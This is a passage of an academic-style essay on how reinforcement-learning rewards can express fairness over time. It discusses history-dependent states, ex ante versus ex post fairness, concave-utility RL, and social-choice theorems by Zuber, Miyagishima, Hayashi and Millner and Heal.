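The construction is also too general to support the claim that a sum is enough, because that claim is empty if the state can be the whole history. Suppose an official wants the second item to go to Bob if the first came in a blue box, and to Ann if it came in a red one. If the state includes the colour of the box, a reward can be defined for this goal too.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about transitivity. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes an example from Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so they seem irrational. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying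 at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat "staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering" and "staying at home after refusing to go to Rome" as separate outcomes.

Anyone can use this strategy. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat because of odd feelings about particular pairings. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences are transitive too. Without a limit on such redescriptions, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

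Broome counts two outcomes as different only if their difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also suggests allowing any distinction but requiring people to be indifferent when the difference gives them no reason for a preference. In reinforcement learning, a designer could leave the colour of the box out of the state, or include it and make sure it does not affect the reward. The first recipient's name can stay in the state and affect the reward, because Bob's having nothing is a good reason to give him the next item.

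This solution requires judgements about what is worth caring about. Broome used this requirement to criticise the view, named after David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason requires only consistency. Filipović objects that such judgements are often unclear. In his variant, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused to visit them. Filipović argues that we must decide whether Maurice's preference is reasonable before we can say whether this feeling justifies treating staying at home as a different outcome. But the rule was supposed to tell us whether the preference is reasonable.

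Fairness raises similar questions. If a country let its last vaccine delivery expire, some people would see a reason to send it less next time, while others would say that its patients were not to blame. Broome's rule requires a designer to settle this question before adding wasted doses to the reward, but it doesn't provide the answer. This limit seems acceptable to me, since a theory of consistency could not provide the answer either.

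The philosopher James Dreier tries to avoid these judgements. He asks Maurice to imagine a choice that Maurice could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home without the cowardice of having refused to go mountaineering. If Maurice would stay at home, his preferences form a consistent order; otherwise, they are intransitive even after the redescription. Transitivity therefore excludes some combinations of real and imaginary preferences.

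Filipović replies that Herb can easily have the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires, so the test does not exclude any pattern of actual choices. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice, but for her the special case is Rome, because she gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem reasonable, yet she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home under any description. This objection is less convincing than Filipović's, because Dreier could ask about Rome instead, and Mauricette presumably prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates this reply and says that it would require people to check many more imaginary comparisons.

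One can also accept that expected utility theory is empty as a test of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes this response, which treats the theory as a way to organise and describe a person's desires. That is enough for designers, who need a reward that expresses their goal, not a proof that the goal is rational. But they then cannot use the theorems to argue that an evaluator who cares about the past is making a mistake.

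### Histories that contradict their own record

Richer descriptions cause another problem for the axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory requires a person to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, a requirement Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing drinks for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome should be "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But the theory then requires preferences about an act that leads to "drinking lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

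Adding a record to the state has a similar effect on Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which covers preferences over all finite sequences of transitions, including impossible ones. Suppose Bob gets the first item, but the record at the second step shows that Ann got it. The reward of 1 for giving to Bob when Ann has an item then makes it better to give Bob the second item too. Temporal γ-Indifference requires the evaluator to agree, because putting the same transition before two continuations cannot reverse their order. An evaluator who goes by who actually has the items would prefer to give the second one to Ann, which violates the axiom even though the state includes the past. To satisfy it, they would have to judge impossible histories by the record instead of by what happened.

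Dreier thinks preferences about impossible options are less of a problem than they seem, because people can often imagine such options and say what they would prefer. Some theories also avoid them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh attach a future to a past only if the future starts in the state where the past ended. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, people need preferences only about things they consider possible, although these preferences usually don't determine a unique set of beliefs. A designer who already has a utility can use the change-in-utility reward without any of these axioms. The problem therefore affects one justification for using a sum more than it affects the use of memory.

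A contradictory record can also arise in practice and make the reward unfair. If a delivery to Ann fails but the system counts it anyway, the agent will earn its reward for giving the next item to Bob, even though Ann never received hers.

### Limits on what the state may record

The claim that a sum of per-step rewards is enough becomes substantive again if the state's memory is limited. Suppose four items are divided between Ann and Bob, the utility is the smaller of their two totals, and the state includes only the step number and the latest recipient. The histories AAB and ABB lead to the same state at the fourth step, but the last item should go to Bob after AAB and to Ann after ABB. A reward that depends only on this state and the action cannot favour the right choice in both cases. If the state also includes Ann's running total, a suitable reward exists.

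*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* shows how to derive a minimal memory from the evaluator's preferences. It treats two histories as equivalent if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- the evaluator is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both;
- they remain equivalent if the same next step follows both.

The memory then needs to record only which group of equivalent histories the actual history belongs to. For an evaluator who cares only about final totals, AB and BA belong to the same group. The method requires the evaluator to compare the same plan after different pasts. Nobody ever has to choose between those pasts, but each of them is possible.

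A minimal memory still includes whatever the evaluator cares about, so the official with the coloured boxes would need to record the colours. Filipović argues that limits on redescribing outcomes allow too much if they are based only on a person's own interests, while stricter limits need a further theory of what people should care about. His alternative is to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. By analogy, a designer could require additivity without any record of the past for a robot in a maze, but drop that requirement for a vaccine programme. The requirement would stay meaningful, but the vaccine programme would lose the computational benefits of a Markov reward, which are the main practical reason for adding memory.

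The agent and its overseers should also be able to observe the record. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent does, so the designer could keep the record and supply the correct rewards. But if the agent can't see who got the first item, it can't tell which second recipient will earn the reward. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to have received the first item, giving the second to either of them earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't use the reward to choose fairly, even though the total for each history is correct.

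These limits can conflict. Running totals are compact and easy to check, but they leave out how long Bob was behind, which matters to anyone who dislikes long turns. Recording how long each person has been behind would fix this, but it would make the state larger and give the overseers more to verify.

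## The view that fairness belongs to the policy, not to the reward

A designer who adds a record to the state still values each history separately and then averages over the histories a policy may produce. On the fourth view, the designer judges the policy itself by the whole distribution of its outcomes. Each stakeholder can then have an ordinary reward that adds up over time, such as one point per item. The designer considers fairness only when comparing policies, so no reward has to express it.

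### Fair outcomes and fair chances

Let G be the list of the stakeholders' returns in one history, and W the welfare function that turns such a list into one number. G is random if the policy or the environment is, so the designer can take the average at two different points:

- Ex post fairness, E[W(G)], is the average welfare of the histories. The designer works out W for each possible history and then averages.
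- Ex ante fairness, W(E[G]), is the welfare of the average returns. The designer averages each stakeholder's return first and then applies W.

Ex ante and ex post fairness are always equal if W is a sum, but they can differ if W is the minimum. Suppose a mother has one indivisible treat and tosses a fair coin to decide which of her two children gets it. The returns are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the smaller one is 0 either way, so ex post fairness is 0. But each child gets half a treat on average, so ex ante fairness is one half. If she gives the treat to a particular child without tossing the coin, both measures are 0.

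The table compares five policies for giving two items to Ann and Bob, again with the minimum as W.

| Policy | Average items for Ann and Bob | Ex ante fairness | Ex post fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always AA | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always AB | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One toss between AA and BB | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate toss for each item | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One toss between AB and BA | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

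Ex ante fairness is the same for the last four policies, although under one of them somebody always ends up with nothing.

### Diamond's objection and Machina's mother

Economists have argued about fair chances since 1955, when John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities. If every individual and society as a whole satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everybody prefers, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

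Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that a weighted sum of people's utilities leaves no room for valuing equal chances. If society is indifferent between Ann getting the only item and Bob getting it, the sum also makes it indifferent between giving the item to Ann for certain and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance.

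Machina (1989) turned the objection into a story in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, and Hayashi (2015) retells it in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*. A mother doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either child outright. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to put this preference in writing. He loses, produces her signed statement, and demands another toss, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail. She answers "You had your chance!" and refuses.

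Hayashi points out that if the mother had agreed to a second toss, the whole plan would have given Abigail a one-quarter chance of the treat and Benjamin three quarters. If she agreed every time Benjamin lost, up to a limit of ten tosses, Abigail's chance would be less than one in a thousand. Yet Benjamin's argument is correct if the mother applies W(E[G]) afresh after the first toss, because giving the treat to Abigail now has an ex ante value of 0 and tossing again has a value of one half. To refuse consistently, she has to judge the whole plan from the start, including the outcome that didn't happen.

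### Why a running total does not help

The mother's preference violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about mixing lotteries. She finds "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it" equally good. Mixing each half and half with "Abigail gets it" turns the first into Abigail for certain and the second into the fair coin. Independence requires the mother to find these mixtures equally good too, but she prefers the coin.

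This example has only one step, so the problem does not come from how the evaluator combines different times. The fair evaluator who takes the minimum for each history accepts independence for lotteries and rejects independence over time. An evaluator who cares only about ex ante fairness does the reverse. Average returns depend only on the chances at each step, so this evaluator is indifferent between one toss for AA or BB and a separate toss for each item. Fishburn's condition of additive independence requires this indifference, but his theorem also assumes expected utility, which this evaluator rejects.

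Keeping a running total of who has received what solves the problem of fairness over time, but it can't make a coin toss better than both of its outcomes. However much the state records, each history has a fixed return, and the value of the toss is the average of the returns for its two results, which can't be higher than both.

A defender of state augmentation could record the toss. If tossing a coin is a separate action, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can have a utility of 1 and "Abigail gets the treat without a toss" a utility of 0, and an ordinary reward for tossing is enough. But a reinforcement-learning policy usually draws its actions at random without recording the probabilities. When it picks Abigail, the history looks the same whether Benjamin had an even chance or none. The designer would have to record the probabilities the policy used, and those are facts about the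 policy, which the fourth view says we should judge.

### Optimising over state-action frequencies

Standard dynamic programming does not find the policy with the highest W(E[G]), because W is not a sum. Researchers instead describe each policy by its state-action frequencies, also called its occupancy measure. These are the average proportions of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

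d(s, a) = (1 − γ)[P₁(s, a) + γP₂(s, a) + γ²P₃(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. To find a stakeholder's expected return, we multiply each frequency by that stakeholder's reward, add up the results and divide by 1 − γ.

Any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. So if W is concave, meaning that the welfare of an average of two lists is never below the average of their welfares, a search over frequencies can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this hidden convexity, because the same problem is generally not convex when we write it in terms of the policy's action probabilities. We get the policy from the best frequencies by division. If the agent is in a state on 20% of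 all steps, and is in that state and gives to Ann on 15% of all steps, it should give to Ann there with probability 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

Suppose an agent with a single state gives items to Ann or Bob forever, and the welfare function is √a + √b, where a and b are their shares. When Ann's share is 0.8, welfare rises at a rate of 0.56 with a small increase in her share and 1.12 with a small increase in Bob's. The agent can improve by using these rates as rewards, so that an item for Bob counts twice as much as one for Ann. The rates change as Bob's share grows, and both are 0.71 when the shares are equal. At that point every policy earns the same reward. No fixed reward can single out the equal policy, even though it alone maximizes welfare. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem that generalizes this, with the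 gradient of the utility acting as a reward that depends on the policy.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that listing every frequency is impractical when there are many states or actions. Algorithms for large problems therefore adjust the policy directly. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a method can still reach the global optimum, using the problem's hidden convexity. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, work from 2025 estimates the frequencies with a statistical model, and its error bounds can depend on the model's complexity instead of the number of state-action pairs.

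Constrained decision processes also fit this framework. The total expected return and each stakeholder's expected return are linear in the frequencies, so if the environment is known, a standard linear program can maximize the total while keeping each stakeholder's expected return at or above a minimum. If each child's expected share of the treat must be at least 0.4, the mother can give it to Abigail with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, but she can't pick a child without randomizing.

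### Generalised Gini welfare

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) applies a family of welfare functions called generalised Gini to expected returns. The designer sorts the stakeholders from worst off to best off and assigns them decreasing weights. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, average returns of 10 for Ann and 2 for Bob have a welfare of ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.67. Returns of 6 and 5 have a higher welfare, 5.33, despite their lower total. If nearly all the weight is on the worst off, the function approaches the minimum return, and if the weights are nearly equal, it approaches the average.

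Siddique and colleagues prove that at least one best policy for this objective depends only on the current state and so needs no memory of earlier ones, though it may have to choose at random. They also give an example in which the best policy from the starting state stops being the best once the agent reaches a later state. The agent is then in the same position as the mother after the first toss.

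They tested the method on three simulated tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights at a junction, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. Agents trained on generalised Gini welfare produced more equal results than agents trained on the plain average, but usually with a somewhat lower average. For the otters and abalone, the score was the welfare of the average returns over 50 test runs, so it measured ex ante fairness. One of the three algorithms, a version of the deep Q-network, optimised the expected welfare instead. They acknowledge this and point out that for a concave W the expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected returns.

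Adding running totals to the state and rewarding each change in welfare gives rewards that add up to expected welfare, which is the ex post measure. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this, but concludes that the method is equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns, the ex ante measure it argues for. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓ and a single treat, the running-total reward is ⅓ whichever child gets the treat. A fair coin toss is therefore also worth ⅓, so an agent trained on this reward would have no reason to toss the coin, even though the toss has an ex ante value of ½.

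### One run or an infinite average

State-action frequencies are averages over all the histories a policy might produce, but a policy in the real world may run only a few times, or once. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much a designer loses by optimising the infinite average when the evaluator will judge the frequencies in n actual runs. For an ordinary reward the loss is zero. For other objectives, they prove that with high probability it is at most of the order of

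L · T · √(S/n),

ignoring a logarithmic factor, where T is the length of a run, S the number of states, and L how sharply the objective responds to changes in the frequencies. Four times as many runs halve this limit. The actual loss in a given problem can be much smaller.

Experiments in three very small environments tested whether this matters in practice, judging each policy on single runs. In the first, the agent had to visit three states equally often in six steps. In the second, it had to choose between risky and safe investments, and in the third, it had to match the proportions of time that an expert spent in two states. In all three, the policy that was best for a single run did better than the policy that was best for the infinite average. In the first environment, the single-run policy always visited the states equally often because it could take into account where it had already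 been. The infinite-average policy chose at random and sometimes visited them unevenly.

Although none of these tasks is about fairness, visiting three states equally often is much like dividing six items equally among three people. If each item goes to a random person, each person gets two on average, but the chance that everyone gets exactly two is 12%. An agent that remembers who got the earlier items can make sure that everyone gets two.

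Repetition reduces the gap between the two measures. Suppose the mother tosses a separate coin for each of n treats, and we measure the share of treats that goes to whichever child gets fewer. The expected share is 0 for one treat, 0.25 for two, 0.31 for four and 0.46 for a hundred, approaching the ex ante value of 0.5. This works only if the same two children share all the treats. If a hospital tosses a coin between two new patients every day, the patient who loses on Monday gains nothing when somebody else wins on Tuesday, so averaging over runs is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one.

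Longer runs don't always help either. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) disproves a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the difference fades when a run never ends. Its counterexample is an agent whose first action puts it in one of two states forever. If the agent chooses at random, it splits its time evenly between the states on average across runs, but in each run it stays in one state. A coin toss that decides which of two towns gets a permanent hospital has the same structure.

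A designer who will be judged on one run can return to the method of the previous view. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, add the frequencies so far to the state. This gives an ordinary decision process, which always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. Ex post fairness therefore requires memory but not randomisation, the reverse of ex ante fairness. However, they prove that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Their planning algorithm still beat the policy for the infinite average in nearly all their tests. In a task where the score was the worst of three costs, it reduced the score from 1.17 to 1.07, compared with 1.23 for acting at random.

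### When a fair chance is enough

Critics of ex ante fairness object that a policy can be perfectly fair in expectation and still leave every actual history unequal. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that if each good has the same chance of going to each person, nobody expects to prefer another person's share to their own. The proof doesn't require separate draws for different goods, so a single draw that gives one person everything also meets the ex ante standard. An allocation that fails this standard can even be more likely to produce a fair outcome than one that meets it. In an example from *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026), one allocation is envy-free ex ante but has less than a 1% chance of an envy-free outcome, while another fails the ex ante test but has a 99% chance.

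Supporters can reply that a fair chance is sometimes all that people can share. Only one child can get the single treat, so ex post fairness is 0 for both a fair toss and blatant favouritism. A measure that gives both the same score is incomplete. An option can also score higher on ex post fairness even though everyone likes it less. Suppose the mother could cut the treat, but doing so would ruin most of it and leave each child with a tenth. Ex post fairness would rise from 0 to 0.1, but two children who care about their expected share would both prefer the coin toss.

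*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that society already accepts some policies that treat people equally ex ante but not ex post, notably randomised experiments. These experiments support the view less than they seem to, because the doctors in a medical trial usually don't know which treatment is better, so they aren't knowingly giving one group less. The same paper quotes the economists Atkinson and Stiglitz, who reported in 1980 that some writers took ex ante welfare as the natural standard while others thought it unacceptable as a basis for taxation.

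The reply also applies only when equal outcomes are impossible or would require a large sacrifice. It doesn't justify tossing a coin between AA and BB when Ann and Bob could have one item each. In such cases a designer can ask for both kinds of fairness. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes research on "best-of-both-worlds" division, which combines exact fairness ex ante with a looser standard for each outcome. One such standard is that any envy would disappear if we removed one good from the other person's share. With three equal items, Ann and Bob can toss a coin for the first one and then take turns, which requires both randomness and a memory of who went first. Each expects 1.5 items, and neither can end up more than one item behind.

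Equal outcomes are harder to achieve when the agent has to decide before it knows what will come next. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) consider an allocator who divides one unit of a resource among n people. The people arrive one at a time, each with a random benefit per unit, and the allocator must settle each person's share before seeing the next. They compare this allocator with a "prophet" who knows all the benefits in advance. For ex ante fairness, an allocator who knows the probabilities can always achieve at least half of the prophet's welfare, whether W is the average, the minimum or one of a range of functions in between. For ex post fairness with the minimum, the best possible guarantee is 1/n of the prophet's welfare, which giving everyone an equal share already achieves. If the allocator has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of samples,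 the ex ante guarantee for the minimum also falls to 1/n.

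## Whether a fair and consistent evaluator can ignore the past

The mother who refuses a second coin toss sticks to her plan by counting a chance that has already passed. Evaluators who care about equality between whole lives also need to consider the past, even when nothing is random. If they forget that Ann received the first item, they have no reason to give the second one to Bob. Yet economists usually consider it rational to ignore the past, since nobody can change it. Hayashi calls this the principle of being forward-looking, and doubts that it suits decisions on behalf of a group.

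### Zuber's theorem

Consider three requirements for an evaluator who ranks plans for several stakeholders:

- Unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If every stakeholder finds one plan at least as good as another, so does the evaluator, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the evaluator.
- Time consistency. A plan judged better today is still judged better when its later part is reached.
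- History independence. The ranking of possible futures does not depend on what has already happened.

Stéphane Zuber proved in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) that an evaluator can meet all three only if each stakeholder's utility is additive and the evaluation is a weighted sum of those utilities.

A simple case shows where the sum comes from. Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about the total number of units they receive over their lives. By unanimity, the evaluator then needs only the two totals. Suppose also that the evaluator finds totals of 4 for Ann and 4 for Bob exactly as good as 2 for Ann and 7 for Bob.

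1. Imagine that Ann has already received 2 units and Bob 4. The remaining choice is between 2 more units for Ann and 3 more for Bob. By time consistency, the evaluator is indifferent.
2. By history independence, the evaluator must also be indifferent between 2 more for Ann and 3 more for Bob after any other past, such as one in which Ann has received nothing and Bob 7.
3. After that past, the final totals will be either 2 and 7 or 0 and 10. By time consistency, these must be equally good from the start.

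So 3 units for Bob make up for Ann losing 2 units, even when those are her last two. The rate of exchange between them never changes. If the evaluator's preferences are also continuous, they must follow a weighted sum, in this case 3 times Ann's total plus 2 times Bob's. Someone who cares about equality would want the rate to change as Ann became poorer.

The evaluator can ignore the past only if the stakeholders' preferences don't depend on it. If two plans differ only in what Ann gets, unanimity requires the evaluator to rank them as she does. If her ranking depended on her past, the evaluator's would too.

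The theorem derives the additivity of value, both over time and across people, from requirements that sound much more modest. This makes it a strong defence of adding up rewards for people who think the past shouldn't affect how we evaluate the future. People who think equality between lives matters can instead read it as proof that a consistent evaluator who respects unanimity needs a memory, and the mathematics doesn't settle which reading is right.

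A weighted sum can still favour feeding whoever is hungry today, but it can't favour Bob because his life has gone badly so far.

### Al and Bill

In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima (2023) approaches the conflict through a duty to the poor. In the paper's example, Al was born rich and Bill poor, but Al wasted his wealth while Bill saved, and Bill is now richer. In the numerical version, Al consumes 20 units in the first period and nothing afterwards, while Bill consumes nothing in the first period and 10 units in every later one. The question is whether Bill should now give Al 2 units per period.

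One possible principle is that, if everyone has the same preferences and each person's consumption will stay constant from now on, a transfer from someone better off to someone who would otherwise have nothing is an improvement regardless of the past. This principle is modest because it covers only transfers to the destitute, but Miyagishima proves that no evaluator can combine it with unanimity and time consistency.

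The proof compares four plans. Al and Bill both value a unit of consumption at 1 and have a discount factor of ½. Consuming a constant amount in every period from the second onwards is then worth that same amount at the start, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

| Plan | First period (Al, Bill) | Every later period (Al, Bill) | Lifetime value (Al, Bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No transfer | 20, 0 | 0, 10 | 20, 10 |
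| 2. Bill supports Al | 20, 0 | 2, 8 | 22, 8 |
| 3. Equal start, Bill keeps a little | 8, 8 | 12, 2 | 20, 10 |
| 4. Equal start, Bill gets nothing | 8, 8 | 14, 0 | 22, 8 |

After the first period, the duty to the destitute makes plan 2 better than plan 1, and time consistency makes it better from the start. Both men are indifferent between plans 1 and 3, and between plans 2 and 4. Unanimity therefore makes plan 4 better than plan 3, and time consistency means it is still better after the first period. But plan 4 then leaves Bill with nothing while Al has 14, so the duty to the destitute requires plan 3 to be better than plan 4.

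An evaluator who always helps whoever will be worst off from now on runs into this problem because different people are worst off at different times. Future-directed equality was unstable for the same reason. Miyagishima keeps unanimity and time consistency but gives up the duty to help regardless of the past, arguing that this duty leaves no room for responsibility.

The replacement rule takes past consumption into account. For each person, the evaluator works out the constant level of consumption, starting from the first period, that would be as good for them as their actual life. The best plan is the one in which the lowest of these levels is highest. In the example, a constant level c from the first period is worth 2c, so Al's life without the transfer is equivalent to a constant 10 and Bill's to a constant 5. The transfer would change these to 11 and 4, so the evaluator rejects it.

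The argument for the rule has three steps. Time consistency lets the evaluator judge any choice by comparing whole lives from the start. Unanimity then lets the evaluator replace each life with an equally good constant one. Finally, under an equity condition, narrowing the gap between two constant lives never makes things worse, no matter how much the better-off person loses. Together with a continuity condition, these steps lead to comparing the lowest levels.

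That equity condition is extreme, but Miyagishima derives it from a milder one, which requires approving transfers only between people with the same preferences and the same past consumption. The derivation also requires assuming that the ranking of constant lives does not depend on people's utility functions or discount factors. Without that assumption, many less extreme rules remain possible, including adding up a concave function of each person's lifetime utility, as lifetime priority does. So the case for taking the past into account is stronger than the case for looking only at the worst-off life.

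The rule sometimes helps people who wasted their money. If Bill's savings gave him 30 units per period instead of 10, his life would be equivalent to a constant 15, which is more than Al's 10. The rule would then transfer 5 units per period to Al and bring both lives to 12.5. Miyagishima considers it too harsh to leave even imprudent people in severe poverty. But with the original numbers, the rule leaves Al with nothing forever, because whether he gets help depends on how well Bill's life has gone. An evaluator who wants to guarantee Al a minimum has to add that as a separate requirement.

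The rule records how much Al consumed, so it doesn't measure responsibility directly. It would treat him the same if a thief had taken the rest of his fortune. A designer who cares about the difference would have to record why people became poor as well as what they received.

### The ant and the grasshopper

Hayashi starts from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each has two units of food in summer. Ant eats one and stores the other, and Grasshopper eats both. In the ancient version, Ant keeps the stored unit in winter, while in Disney's version the ants take Grasshopper in. If they split the stored unit equally, Ant gets 1.5 units over the two seasons and Grasshopper gets 2.5, which looks unfair when judged from the start. If Ant keeps it, each gets 2.

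Time consistency supports whichever division the evaluator planned in summer. Hayashi finds that answer inadequate because it amounts to telling Grasshopper to die on the ground that "we decided that before". Consistency by itself is also easy to achieve. Someone could plan to eat a double portion of cake today and equal portions on all later days, and then follow the plan. This is consistent, but it gives today special status for no reason.

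Hayashi therefore also requires that any general principle the evaluation satisfies at the start should still hold after every history, once the evaluator has updated the evaluation consistently. Particular weights may change, but the form of the evaluation should not. Treating people interchangeably does not meet this requirement. For example, an evaluator who maximises the smaller of two animals' lifetime totals can treat them interchangeably in spring, but by winter has to know which one ate more in summer.

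Several principles pass the test if everyone has the same discount factor. The evaluator can compare any two plans, and does so transitively and continuously. Unanimity holds for people's discounted utilities. A mixture of two equally good distributions of these utilities is at least as good as either. People whose utilities are the same under both plans do not affect the ranking. Adding the same amount to everybody's discounted utility also leaves the ranking unchanged.

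Only two families of evaluations satisfy all of these principles. Let U be a person's discounted utility from now on, and a that person's weight, so that the evaluator maximises one of these:

- additive: a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃U₃ + …
- exponential: −a₁e^(−λU₁) − a₂e^(−λU₂) − a₃e^(−λU₃) − …

The number λ (lambda) measures aversion to inequality. In the additive family, the weights stay fixed and the past is irrelevant. In the exponential family, a person's weight falls as their past utility rises. The reason is a property of exponentials. After t steps, a person's lifetime utility is their past utility P plus γᵗ times their utility from now on, and

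e^(−λ(P + γᵗU)) = e^(−λP) × e^(−λγᵗU).

The past becomes a multiplying factor, which the evaluator can absorb into each person's weight. Each new weight is the old weight times e^(−λP), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The new λ is γᵗ times the old one.

For example, suppose Ant and Grasshopper start with equal weights and λ is 0.69, so that each unit of past utility halves a person's weight. If a unit of food gives one unit of utility, the summer multiplies Ant's weight by ½ and Grasshopper's by ¼. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. With γ = 0.9, the best division then gives Ant the whole stored unit.

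That result depends on treating every bite as equally valuable. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the food eaten, so the first bites matter most. The same rule now gives about 0.6 of the unit to Ant and 0.4 to Grasshopper. The evaluator still takes the summer into account, but this only moves the division away from equal shares and doesn't leave Grasshopper to starve.

Hayashi's theorem assumes at least three people, because the proof that the evaluation splits into one term per person needs them. This matters little for the fable, since one can add a third animal whose utility never changes.

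The decline of λ is more troubling. With γ = 0.9, inequality aversion after 20 steps is 12% of what it was at the start. Utility that arrives so late adds little to anyone's discounted lifetime total, so it can do little to make those totals unequal. If a designer chose γ just to keep the computation manageable, the agent would gradually stop giving weight to new inequalities for a reason unrelated to ethics.

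### Stakeholders who discount differently

Memory can be necessary even if nobody cares about equality. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who maximise the sum of their utilities. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's reward is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are one day later, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day comes, they face the original choice and take the 10 instead.

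Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group have different discount factors, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimity is either time inconsistent or follows a single member's preferences. They also ran laboratory experiments in which subjects chose for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Zuber (2011) concludes in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* that a stationary social welfare function, the kind usually used in macroeconomics, can respect unanimity only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

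Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the definition of time consistency in this work is too strong. They distinguish time consistency from two other properties:

- Time invariance means that the evaluator ranks futures in the same way at every date and after every history.
- Stationarity, Koopmans's condition about deleting a shared first period, concerns the ranking at a single date.

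Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines time invariance with stationarity, so their theorem does not rule out a group that is time consistent but not time invariant. Millner and Heal show that such a group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step. After one day, Constantine's weight falls to 0.38 and Patience's rises to 0.62. Waiting for 15 is then worth about 10.3, which is more than taking 10 immediately, so the couple sticks to its plan.

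The laboratory subjects never revisited their choices, so Millner and Heal take the results as evidence against stationarity only. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending, in which Adams and colleagues rejected a model with a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for one in which the members' weights change over time in this way.

The changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each member's lifetime utility, including the part already enjoyed. Millner and Heal illustrate this with twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A time-consistent planner gives each twin half and never revises the split. A time-invariant planner also starts with equal shares, but ten years later, when Ada has spent most of hers, it gives her some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Most people would probably find this unfair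 to Bertha.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) brings the problem into reinforcement learning. An agent chooses each day between play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1, and always working has a value of 3. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. But by the same calculation, the best plan the next day is again to play once before working. The agent keeps postponing work and ends up always playing, which is the worst plan.

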